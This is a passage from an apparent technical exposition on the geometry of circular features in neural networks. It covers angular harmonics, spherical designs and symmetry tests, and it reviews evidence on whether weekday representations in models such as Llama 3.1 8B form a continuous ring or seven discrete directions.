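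If m is less than n, only the frequency-0 term remains. Averaging over a uniform ring leaves the same term, so the polygon and the ring have equal mth moments in every direction. At m = n, the terms at frequencies n and −n also remain, and for a polygon with a corner at angle 0 they add cos(nφ)/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the moment.

| Cycle | First moment that depends on direction | Value along direction φ | Range |
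|---|---|---|---|
| Four seasons | fourth | 3/8 + cos(4φ)/8 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Seven weekdays | seventh | cos(7φ)/64 | −0.0156 to 0.0156 |
| Twelve months | twelfth | 0.2256 + cos(12φ)/2048 | 0.2251 to 0.2261 |

The kurtosis of the seasons, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance of 1/4, varies between 1 and 2 depending on direction, so varimax can find the two lines through the seasons. It cannot single out axes for weekdays or months, because their kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction, as it is for the uniform ring. The fourth-order search of Ribot and colleagues has the same limitation. So does any method that uses only cumulants up to the sixth order, since moments up to a given order determine the cumulants up to that order. Any axes these methods return for a weekday block come from chance or unequal frequencies.

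The twelve months have constant kurtosis because the lowest frequency in the data is 12. They also look the same after a quarter turn, since 12 is divisible by 4, but that symmetry isn't enough to make their kurtosis vary. Three evenly spaced points have constant kurtosis too, but a method based on skewness can detect them because their third moment is cos(3φ)/4, which varies with direction.

Mathematicians call such point sets *spherical designs*. Jatoi and Zhuang (2026), in *Nested Spherical Designs of Optimal Order*, define a spherical t-design as a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average as over the whole sphere. On a circle, this means the harmonics c₁ to c_t are all zero. *Additive Combinatorics* (2017) proves that the corners of a regular n-gon form a t-design whenever n is at least t + 1. A regular heptagon is therefore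 a 6-design, and no set of fewer points on the circle is one. The definition includes polynomials in both coefficients, so all mixed moments below the seventh order are the same for the heptagon and the ring.

A t-design need not be a regular polygon. Jatoi and Zhuang give an example that combines the corners of two regular nine-sided polygons, one rotated by three-tenths of the spacing between corners, and this set matches the ring up to order 8. But a t-design cannot be very uneven. Jatoi and Zhuang show that the share of its points in any arc differs from the arc's share of the circle by at most 1/(t + 1). For example, if the first six harmonics are zero, the difference is at most one seventh.

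### Testing for a cycle

The seventh moment is an inefficient way to look for seven points, because the seventh power of a cosine contains the frequencies 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the first three only add noise to the estimate. The seventh harmonic isolates frequency 7. Its length is 1 for the idealised week and 0 for a uniform ring.

Scatter around the points makes this harmonic smaller. If each angle has independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ, in radians, then

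E[exp(in(θ + ε))] = E[exp(inθ)] · E[exp(inε)] = c_n exp(−n²σ²/2).

What matters is the size of the noise relative to the gaps between points. If σ is a third of the gap, the nth harmonic falls to 0.11 for any regular n-gon. (On a ring of radius 1, a scatter of 0.17 in each coordinate gives about 10 degrees of angular noise.)

An analyst estimates c_n by averaging exp(inθ) over N points. If the true angles are uniform, the length of this average exceeds √(3/N) about 5% of the time, so a length above this threshold is evidence against uniformity. For 1,000 points, the threshold is 0.055. For several lengths of the true harmonic, the table gives roughly how many independent points this test needs to detect it 90% of the time.

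| Angular noise | Seasons (n = 4) | Weekdays (n = 7) | Months (n = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.78; 10 points | 0.47; 30 points | 0.11; 500 points |
| 15° | 0.58; 20 points | 0.19; 180 points | 0.007; 120,000 points |
| 20° | 0.38; 45 points | 0.05; 2,500 points | 0.0002; 260 million points |

For weekdays with 10 degrees of noise, a test based on the seventh moment would need about 40,000 points instead of 30, even if the analyst knew which direction to test. Months suddenly become hard to tell apart as the noise grows. With 20 degrees of noise, an unlabelled cloud of months is practically indistinguishable from a uniform ring, and its axes are arbitrary.

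This procedure is a variant of the *Rayleigh test*, the most common test for unevenly distributed angles. The ordinary Rayleigh test uses only the length of c₁, which *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* (2026) gives as the usual measure of how peaked a distribution of angles is. That length is close to zero for both evenly spaced peaks and uniform data, so the test can hardly distinguish them. *Grouped circular data in biology* finds the same weakness in grouped angles.

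*Circular data in biology* (Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper, 2018) recommends multiplying the angles by the expected number of peaks before the test, which amounts to using c_n. The authors simulated 10,000 samples of 25 angles from two equal peaks on opposite sides of the circle. Doubling the angles first gave the Rayleigh test the highest power of all the tests they compared. The Hermans–Rasson test did almost as well without doubling, so it may be a better choice when the number of peaks is uncertain. Landler and colleagues warn that multiplying the angles assumes evenly spaced peaks of equal size, which is restrictive.

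The evidence for a regular week is a large seventh harmonic, c₇, together with c₁ to c₆ close to zero. A large c₇ alone doesn't show that there are seven points, because a single cluster with a spread of 10 degrees has a c₇ of 0.47 and a c₁ of 0.98. The analyst should also choose n before looking at the data. Someone who tries the first 12 harmonics and reports the largest needs a threshold of about √(5.5/N) to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%.

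In a finite sample almost no harmonic is exactly zero, so applying the rule literally would nearly always give g = 1. Sharon and Xu treat each possible symmetry as a hypothesis and reject it if the harmonics that should be zero are too large. A twelve-fold cycle is also six-fold, four-fold, three-fold and two-fold, and their procedure uses these relations to limit the overall chance of rejecting a true symmetry. Data that pass the test may still have a slight asymmetry that the sample is too small to reveal.

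### Seven directions instead of two axes

If a test confirms a seven-point cycle, the data determine seven directions in the plane, 51.4 degrees apart. No two of them are perpendicular, so at most one axis of a frame can pass through a day. If the first axis points at Monday, the second falls between Tuesday and Wednesday on one side and between Saturday and Sunday on the other. The list of seven directions therefore describes the block most faithfully, although a frame may still be convenient for calculations.

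The seasons are unusual because their four directions lie along two perpendicular lines, one at each end, and so determine a basis up to the order and sign of its axes. The months contain three such pairs of lines, and the cycle gives no reason to choose one pair over the other two.

Crystallographers face the same problem when they record the orientation of a symmetrical crystal. *Statistics of ambiguous rotations* (Arnold, Jupp and Schaeben, 2017) represents an object with r-fold symmetry (r ≥ 3) by r unit vectors spaced at equal angles in a plane. Two lists count as the same if they differ only in their starting point, and for some objects reversing the order makes no difference either.

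The vectors always average to zero, so Arnold and colleagues encode them in a tensor of order r, Σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ uᵢ, where each product contains r copies of uᵢ. For even r, they also subtract a part that doesn't depend on the orientation. Within the plane, r is the lowest order that can work, because at every lower order the tensor is the same for all orientations of the polygon. This matches the moment calculation, where the orientation of seven points first affects the moments at the seventh order.

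### Labels and the zero angle

Labels remove the remaining symmetry. An analyst who knows which inputs mention Monday can detect a rotation that moves Monday's point to Tuesday's place, even though the unlabelled cloud looks unchanged. Labels also make a reflection detectable, because it reverses the order of the days.

Labels also make the points much easier to locate. With 20 degrees of noise, it takes about 2,500 unlabelled points just to detect the seven-fold pattern reliably, but 20 labelled examples of each day (140 in all) are enough to estimate each day's average direction to within about 4.5 degrees (one standard error), even if the days' clusters overlap heavily.

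An analyst can then define a unique frame, with the first axis through Monday and the second on Tuesday's side, that anyone with the same labelled data can reproduce. A colleague who starts the week on Sunday will get a different frame that is just as good. Both frames place Tuesday 51 degrees from Monday, which is a finding about the block, but Monday lies at 0 degrees only because the analyst chose to start there.

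Mastrantonio, Jona Lasinio and colleagues (2015), in *On initial direction, orientation and discreteness in the analysis of circular variables*, show how easily such a convention can affect results. They check whether a family of distributions contains every rotated and reflected version of its members. The Gaussian wrapped round a circle meets this condition, but the wrapped exponential doesn't, because its density always falls from angle 0 and jumps back up after a full turn. A researcher who fits it to the same directions measured from north and then from east may reach different conclusions. They found that the existing distributions for discrete points on a circle also fail to meet the condition. The remedy is to add the starting angle and the sense of rotation to the model as parameters.

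### Rings with higher harmonics

A circular feature may need more than two dimensions. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues studied a block that responds to curves of every orientation. They allowed the block 16 dimensions, showed the network artificial curves at each orientation θ, and split the block's response into waves in θ. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each has its own plane, in which the response travels once, twice or three times round a loop as θ makes a full turn. The second wave is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and they use it to explain why some of the network's neurons don't distinguish the two.

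The simplest curve of this kind lies in four dimensions:

(cos θ, sin θ, a cos 2θ, a sin 2θ), with a > 0.

If θ is uniform, each plane on its own contains a uniform ring. The planes still cannot rotate independently, because a point's angle in the second plane is always twice its angle in the first. If the first plane turns by 30 degrees, the second has to turn by 60 degrees, or the points leave the curve.

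No other rotations map the curve to itself, apart from those that also reverse the direction of travel. A rotation preserves distances, so one that maps the curve to itself also preserves distances along it. Because the point moves along the curve at constant speed as θ grows, the rotation can only add a constant to θ, or reverse θ and then add a constant. A frame for a general four-dimensional block has six free angles, and this curve reduces them to one.

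Karjol, Shubham and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms*, state a general condition for planes that turn together. If a function stays the same when its planes turn at rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it can contain only frequencies m₁, m₂, … for which

m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … = 0.

Here the rates are 1 and 2, so the frequencies (2, −1) can survive. They correspond to twice the first angle minus the second, which is constant along the curve.

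This lock between the phases shows up in the third moments but not in the covariance. If the coefficients are z₁ to z₄, the average of (z₁ + iz₂)²(z₃ − iz₄) is a. Rotating only the second plane changes the phase of this average, but rotating both planes by the right amounts does not. In a close parallel from signal processing, third moments can be used to recover a signal from randomly shifted copies, up to one overall shift, as *Moment Constraints and Phase Recovery for Multireference Alignment* (2024) recounts.

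Phase locking matters when an analyst plots the block. PCA can separate the two planes if a is not 1, but it chooses the axes within each plane arbitrarily. Plotting the first coefficient against the third may show a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The same plot shows a lopsided loop after an eighth of a turn in the second plane, and a figure of eight after a quarter turn. An analyst could easily take two such plots for different features. Choosing the second plane's axes so that the third-moment average is real and positive removes this variation and leaves only the shared rotation and the reversal of direction.

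For a discrete cycle, extra harmonics can also add symmetry. After subtracting their mean, the seven points for the days of the week span at most six dimensions, so they can contain at most three planes of waves. If the waves in all three planes are equally strong, every pair of days is the same distance apart, and the points form a simplex like the one-hot code for dog breeds. The simplex's symmetry group contains all 5,040 reorderings of the days, so the geometry no longer shows their calendar order. If the strengths differ, the geometry usually still determines the order.

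The shared rotation in the curve example depends on θ being uniform and on the loop in each plane being a circle. A uniform θ is easy to arrange with artificial images, but natural images may not have one. If one of the loops is an ellipse, its long axis is detectable, which can fix the shared angle up to a few choices.

### Choosing the origin

Angles have no meaning until the analyst chooses a centre. A uniform ring of radius 1 centred at (0.5, 0) is not rotation-invariant about the origin. Apart from the identity, the only orthogonal transformation that leaves it unchanged is the reflection in the line through the origin and the ring's centre. If the analyst subtracts the ring's centre first, every rotation becomes undetectable.

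The offset (0.5, 0) might be a constant signal that some weekday is present, in which case its direction is a real property of the block. It could also be left over from another part of the activation. An analyst can report the offset as one direction and then study the ring around its own centre.

Subtracting the overall mean doesn't always find that centre. As *Additive Combinatorics* points out, a set of points on a circle is a 1-design exactly when its centre of mass is the circle's centre, and unequal frequencies shift the centre of mass. When Monday is three times as frequent as each of the other days, the mean lies 0.22 of a radius towards Monday. Measured from there, evenly spaced days look unevenly spaced. Monday and Tuesday are 63 degrees apart and Thursday and Friday are 42 degrees apart, although the true gaps are all 51.4 degrees.

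If labels are available, averaging the seven daily means with equal weight avoids this problem. Without labels, the analyst can fit a circle to the points and use its centre. This also works for an arc, whose mean may be far from the centre of its circle. For an evenly filled half-circle, the distance between them is 0.64 of the radius.

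## Judge a real case: the days of the week in language models

In a real model, the activations for each day of the week form a cloud, and the seven clouds lie in calendar order round a circle. A plot of them doesn't show whether the arcs between neighbouring days mean anything. If activations fill the whole ring, the data don't fix the angle of the axes within its plane, but if the model has only seven separate states, the data fix seven directions. Several groups have tested this, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

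### Why the days form a ring

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such circles to how often words appear near each other. Let P_s and P_t be the frequencies of two words, and P_st the probability of finding them together in a short stretch of text. Their association is

M_st = (P_st − P_s P_t) / (½(P_st + P_s P_t)),

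which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Simple embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, and the dot products of these vectors approximately reproduce M. The principal components of the vectors are therefore the eigenvectors of M (after centring), and the eigenvalues give their variances.

Suppose the association between two days depends only on the number of days between them, counted the short way round the week, so that M_st = C(s − t). Each row of M is then the previous row shifted by one place, which makes the matrix *circulant*. Multiplying a wave by such a matrix only rescales it:

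Σ_t C(s − t) exp(2πikt/7) = λ_k exp(2πiks/7),

λ_k = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(2πk/7) + C(2) cos(4πk/7) + C(3) cos(6πk/7)].

The waves k and −k have the same eigenvalue because the cosine is the same for both. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency therefore have equal variance, and any rotation of the pair gives equally valid eigenvectors, so Karkada and colleagues state their result only up to rotations within each pair.

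For example, let C be 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for days that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart. Centring removes the constant wave, and the other six dimensions form three planes with eigenvalues of 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30. The plane with the slowest wave holds 62% of the variance, and the days form a regular heptagon in it. PCA finds this plane but can't single out any axes within it, because the variance is the same in every direction.

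Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same mechanism in a small network that compresses lists of the words in a passage and then rebuilds them. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the network arranged the months in a circle. This lets related words help reconstruct each other when the network has few dimensions. But features correlated in a cycle don't always form a circle. In a test with 12 such artificial features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, placed them in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and gave each its own direction when it had 12.

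Both groups measured months, so applying their explanation to weekdays is an argument by analogy. The explanation also assigns one vector to each word, so it predicts seven points on a circle but not whether a model ever uses the space between them.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish between presence-coding and value-coding features. A *presence-coding* feature detects a discrete property, such as whether a word is "Monday", and its geometry may merely reflect which words occur together. A *value-coding* feature represents a number that a linear readout can recover, such as the sine of an angle. Networks trained on modular addition form value-coding circles even though their inputs are uncorrelated. The weekday circle would suggest presence coding if it had only seven states, and value coding if it were a continuous ring.

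### How closely real data follow the symmetry

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how far months depart from the ideal in 17 million words of Wikipedia text. The average association at each calendar distance reproduced the individual associations between months with an R² of 0.87. The typical angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, close to the ideal 30. The four largest eigenvalues formed two pairs of approximately equal values, which perfect symmetry would make exactly equal. Any real difference within a pair gives the loop a long axis that PCA can find.

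Some departures have obvious causes. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they computed the principal components of their word vectors, because its other meaning distorts its position. In a language model, the distortion faded when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. For historical years, the two world wars produced kinks in an otherwise smooth curve.

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of whether the weekday ring is continuous. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that named a time and a day, with every day equally frequent. The ring lay in the plane of the second and third principal components, which held 13.5% and 11.5% of the variance. Differences between days accounted for 91% and 97% of the variance on those components, or about 12.3 and 11.2 percentage points of the total. The variance due to the days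 therefore differs by only about 10% between the two axes.

The angles between neighbouring days ranged from 44 to 60 degrees, compared with 51.4 in a regular heptagon. If these angles are exact, no rotation except the identity maps the seven average positions onto themselves. But the deviations are small, and different prompts might change them.

Even a real long axis would need careful interpretation. In the illustration above, raising the association between Saturday and Sunday by 0.2 splits the leading eigenvalue of 1.35 into about 1.45 and 1.34, and the longer axis then points midway between the two days. PCA would return a stable weekend axis, but only because people often mention Saturday and Sunday together.

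### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, near the output, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. Morning and evening had similar effects. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times at the expected points on the circle.

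In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested continuity by *steering*, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28 of 32, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They moved the activation along this curve in 50 small steps.

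Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and then to Thursday. A straight path between the same points made the answer jump between non-neighbouring days, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without interference, and found a total deviation of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight paths.

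They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve through the seven averages fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

These results are good evidence that the order of the days matters to the output, but weaker evidence that points on the arcs between them mean anything. The curve passes through only seven measured points, and interpolation supplies the rest. Between neighbouring days on a circle, the curved and straight paths are never more than a tenth of a radius apart, so the curve's advantage must come mostly from distant pairs of days. For those pairs, the curve passes through the days in between and the straight line doesn't, so seven separate states would produce the same advantage.

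### Seven directions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues looked for differences between the days and the arcs. They relied on earlier evidence that small changes to the activations a model normally produces have little effect on later layers, while changes to unusual activations have more. Moving along the ring should therefore have about the same effect everywhere if the ring is continuous, but the least effect near the days if it consists of seven states.

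They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using each of the seven days in 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation for each day. But they steered at the day's name in layer 2 and measured the effect seven-eighths of the way through the network, at the full stop at the end of the sentence.

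In Llama, equal steps around the ring changed the output by very unequal amounts. It hardly changed near a day, but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only at the final output.

Gupta and colleagues also computed the *Jacobian*, the matrix describing how the late activation responds to tiny changes in the early one. Its overall size had seven minima round the ring, one at each day. These low-sensitivity regions extended outwards beyond the ring like spokes, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at the days themselves.

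| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The ratios are largest for movement along the ring, but this is the least surprising result. A model that distinguishes Monday from Tuesday has to switch its response somewhere between them, so it should be more sensitive to that movement there. The other rows are more informative because moving towards the centre or out of the ring's subspace doesn't bring an activation closer to another day. In Llama and Mistral, sensitivity to these changes is 9% to 39% higher between the days, which suggests that activations on the arcs are unusual for these models. In GPT-2 XL, the sensitivity is practically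 the same everywhere.

The signal could also arise because steering mainly changes the scores of "Monday", "Tuesday" and the other weekday words as candidates for the next word. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all the weekday words from the output, the signal became much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. They conclude that weekday words amplify the signal but don't fully explain it. They also caution that researchers don't yet know what causes low sensitivity, or whether it reliably identifies the activations a model normally produces.

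### Why early and late steering disagree

Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on weekday-arithmetic questions to compare the two steering results directly. Steering the word for the day in layer 2 again produced a stepwise change, while steering the position of the answer in layer 28 produced a smooth one. The prompts were the same, so the difference comes from which position and layer are steered.

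Steering at the word for the day produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 onwards. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18, but its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. The early ring therefore encodes the day in the question, and the late ring the answer.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the late result is weak evidence about continuity. Few layers remain after layer 28, so changing the activation changes the output almost directly. After layer 2, the remaining layers can suppress small differences near a day and amplify those between days.

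The early result also has a weakness, because seven clusters are almost inevitable at layer 2. The model has had little opportunity by then to combine the word "Monday" with its context, so the activation mostly reflects which of seven words appeared. The steps show that later layers treat the input as one of seven options, but they don't rule out a continuous quantity computed elsewhere in the model. To find one, an analyst has to look for inputs that could place an activation between two days.

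### Time of day barely changes the angle

Time within a day is the natural candidate. If the angle increased steadily with time, each day would span 51.4 degrees, and a time 11 hours from noon would lie about 24 degrees from the middle of its day.

Gupta and colleagues tested 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

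Llama does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Of the variation between the average activations for different hours, 99.8% lay outside it, and the main clock-time direction was at 88 degrees to the plane. In the terms of independent subspace analysis, time of day looks like a separate part of the representation rather than a finer reading of the weekday angle. (The prompts combined every time with every day, so natural text might show more dependence.)

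A steering experiment checked whether the model uses the small shift that remains. The prompts stopped just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference that doesn't follow the ring made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse change made it 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore has a usable direction for time of day that is different from the direction round the weekday ring.

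### Uncertainty moves points inward

An activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean "either Monday or Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues observed probability shifting smoothly between days, which fits this reading.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, their order and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. In layer 28, at the end of the sentence, most activations lay near the spoke of one of the two days. As the sentences favoured one day less strongly, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than round it. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the typical angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed.

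Averages can mislead here because if half the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean falls between the two, where few activations lie. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the clusters separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose clusters overlap too much to separate cleanly. But the arc between neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, is the one that would most naturally represent a mixture of the two. For days two or three apart, the shorter arc passes through other days that aren't in the sentence, so it would be a less natural way to represent a mixture.

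The inward movement suggests a possible meaning for the distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues had already found that the main component of their weekday cluster in GPT-2 measured intensity and changed the radius of the circle, making the whole feature resemble a cone. Confidence might be one source of such differences in radius. Scaling every point to length 1 before studying the angles would discard this information.

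### What natural text looks like

Artificial sentences might lack whatever concept fills the arcs, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane in layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799.

At first sight, the activations in this experiment seem to form a continuous cloud. The activations for each day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 ring radii, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart. The clouds for different days overlapped heavily, and many points fell between days.

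To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days together, leaving the shape and orientation of their ring much the same. When they subtracted the average of the seven versions from each, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared. If the remaining scatter is independent from day to day, the shared shift accounts for about 85% of the original variance.

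The noise formula for angular harmonics can roughly estimate the effect on the axes. After the correction, a scatter of 0.23 radii is about 0.16 in each coordinate, or 9 degrees of angular noise, which gives a seventh harmonic of about 0.5. Before the correction, the noise is about 26 degrees, which is too large for the formula to be accurate. A direct calculation for round Gaussian scatter gives about 0.02. An unlabelled test for seven-fold symmetry would therefore need about 25 independent points after the correction and at least 20,000 before it. These estimates assume evenly spaced days.

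An analyst with only the raw, unlabelled activations would therefore see an almost round cloud, with very little evidence for any direction. The correction uses much more information, because the analyst must know which word is the weekday and run the model on all seven versions. Even without the correction, an analyst with labels and about 4,700 independent excerpts for each weekday could locate each day's average direction to within about 0.4 degrees.

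The correction also places the origin at the centre of the seven versions. In the plane, the text before the weekday adds a shift, and the day adds one of seven points. The angle of a single activation mostly identifies the day when measured from this centre, but from a fixed origin it also depends on the shift.

### Which weekday directions survive

The data support seven labelled directions, each running from the centre of the ring to one day. They appear in calendar order, with neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart when Llama is given the clock-time prompts. Anyone with the same model and prompts should find the same directions without choosing axes first.

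These directions are rays rather than full axes. The ray opposite Monday points between Thursday and Friday, so a negative coefficient along Monday's direction doesn't mean "not Monday". A positive coefficient doesn't identify Monday either, because in a regular heptagon Tuesday and Sunday also score about 0.62 along Monday's direction. To identify the day, an analyst should compare all seven directions.

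No pair of perpendicular axes has comparable support. The two principal components have nearly equal variance, and even if one axis were longer, that could just reflect which days people mention together. So "weekend axis" is a convenient label for one direction in the plane, unless further evidence shows that the model uses that direction.

The claim that the angle measures time continuously has the weakest support. Engels and colleagues found real shifts, but they are small, unrelated phrases can also produce them, and steering along them doesn't change the predicted hour. Some untested concept might still occupy the arcs. Gupta and colleagues didn't find one in natural text, but their sample covers only short excerpts in which the weekday comes last.

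The evidence that the seven directions exist is stronger than the evidence that the model itself treats the days as seven separate states. Llama and Mistral show the expected differences in sensitivity in every direction tested, while GPT-2 XL shows them only along the ring. Gupta and colleagues report detailed tests of time of day, uncertainty and natural text only for Llama.

### Colour and other continuous concepts

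Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the days of the week are an unusually easy case for the seven-state view, because language has only seven of them. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. No day falls halfway between Monday and Tuesday the way orange falls halfway between red and yellow.

If a model represents hue as a continuous ring, descriptions of intermediate hues should fill the arcs between the named colours, and steering halfway from red to yellow should make the model describe something orange. Sensitivity should not dip only at the named colours. The choice of axes would then be arbitrary, apart from any axes that arise only because some hues appear more often than others. But a language model may store a handful of colour names much as it stores the days, so a ring of colour words wouldn't be enough to show continuity.

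Wurgaft and colleagues studied a clearer continuous case in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. They fitted a curve through the average activations for different positions of the car. Steering the activations along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous images. The points between the averages correspond to positions the car can occupy, so interpolation is much easier to justify here than for weekdays.

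Months may lie between weekdays and colours. Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, and the resulting vectors traced a closed curve with many points between the months. When they removed all information about which months occur together, the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" vary with the season and supply the missing information. The time of year, a continuous variable, therefore affects many words besides month names. An analyst could test whether a model's month ring is continuous by checking whether a phrase such as "the middle of January" lands between two months, and whether steering to that point makes the model predict a date in mid-January.

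## Ask whether the network's computation singles out directions

Most of the evidence for axes so far has come from where the activations lie. But the weights that read from a block can also single out some directions, even when the distribution of points is perfectly round. The sensitivity differences that Gupta and colleagues measured around the weekday ring are evidence of this kind.

Suppose a neuron with weight vector w computes ReLU(w·x). The block contributes Vz to the activation x, so its share of the neuron's input is

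w·Vz = (Vᵀw)·z = r·z.

The vector r = Vᵀw is the neuron's *reading direction* in the block. A change of frame rotates z and r together, so r·z stays the same. An analyst who knows the weights can study the reading directions as well as the points, so a rotation is undetectable only if it preserves the distribution of the points and also maps each reading direction onto that of a neuron with the same effect on later layers.

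ReLU matters here because it acts on each neuron separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that a fixed function applied to each coordinate commutes with every rotation only if it is linear. The theorem is about rules for updating weights during training, but the same algebra applies to neurons. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes nonlinear functions that do commute with rotations. One simple function of this kind shrinks a vector by an amount that depends only on its length, but few networks use such functions.

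### Neurons reading a round plane

Suppose points are distributed uniformly on a ring of radius 1. One neuron reads along (1, 0), another along (0, 1), and a later layer adds their outputs. The total is 1 for a point at 0 degrees, 1.41 at 45 degrees and 0 anywhere between 180 and 270 degrees. The points are equally dense at all these angles, but the network responds to them differently.

The preference can almost disappear with more neurons. The table assumes that the reading directions are evenly spread and equal in length, and that a later layer adds all the outputs.

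| Neurons | Gap between reading directions | Smallest total, as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 86.6% |
| 4 | 90° | 70.7% |
| 7 | 51.4° | 97.5% |
| 8 | 45° | 92.4% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 98.1% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 99.5% |

Seven neurons do better than eight because eight evenly spread directions form four opposite pairs. The two neurons in a pair switch on and off at the same line through the origin, so seven neurons have seven different lines but eight have only four.

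Neurons at random angles restore the symmetry much more slowly as their number grows. With 100 evenly spread neurons, the total varies by less than 0.1%, while with 100 independent random angles it typically swings about 16% above and below its average.

Whether a layer singles out directions depends on its outgoing weights as well as its reading directions. Suppose four ReLU neurons read along (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and each writes its output back along its own reading direction. The first coordinate of the result is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(−z₁) = z₁, and the second is z₂ in the same way. The layer returns z exactly, so it singles out no direction, even though each neuron reads along a specific one. Reading directions alone are therefore not enough to show that a block has axes. The analyst also has to check whether the neurons' combined computation singles out directions.

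### Networks that add on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, are the best-understood example. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, recounts that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such networks in 2023 and found that the networks place the input numbers on circles and combine them with trigonometric identities. More recent work has looked at how the directions the neurons read are spread round those circles.

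He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weight for the number x was close to

α cos(ωx + φ), with ω = 2πk/23.

The neuron thus represents x as a point at angle ωx on a circle and projects that point onto the direction at angle −φ. Each neuron learned one of 11 frequencies k, with about 47 neurons per frequency. Within each frequency, the phases φ were nearly uniformly distributed, and their first four angular harmonics were all close to zero. Each neuron's output weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ.

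He and colleagues explain the doubled phase with a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. For inputs x and y, one neuron then adds to the score of answer j an amount proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets peaks at the correct answer and doesn't depend on φ. The other two are noise. They depend on φ only through 2φ and 4φ, so they cancel across the neurons of one frequency if the second and fourth angular harmonics of the phases are zero. Three evenly spaced phases are enough for this, by the harmonic rule for regular polygons, but four are not, because their fourth harmonic is 1. Once the noise has cancelled, an analyst could turn all the reading directions of one frequency by the same angle, and the output phases by twice that angle, without changing any answer,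 so the computation doesn't single out a direction for the group, even though each neuron has its own.

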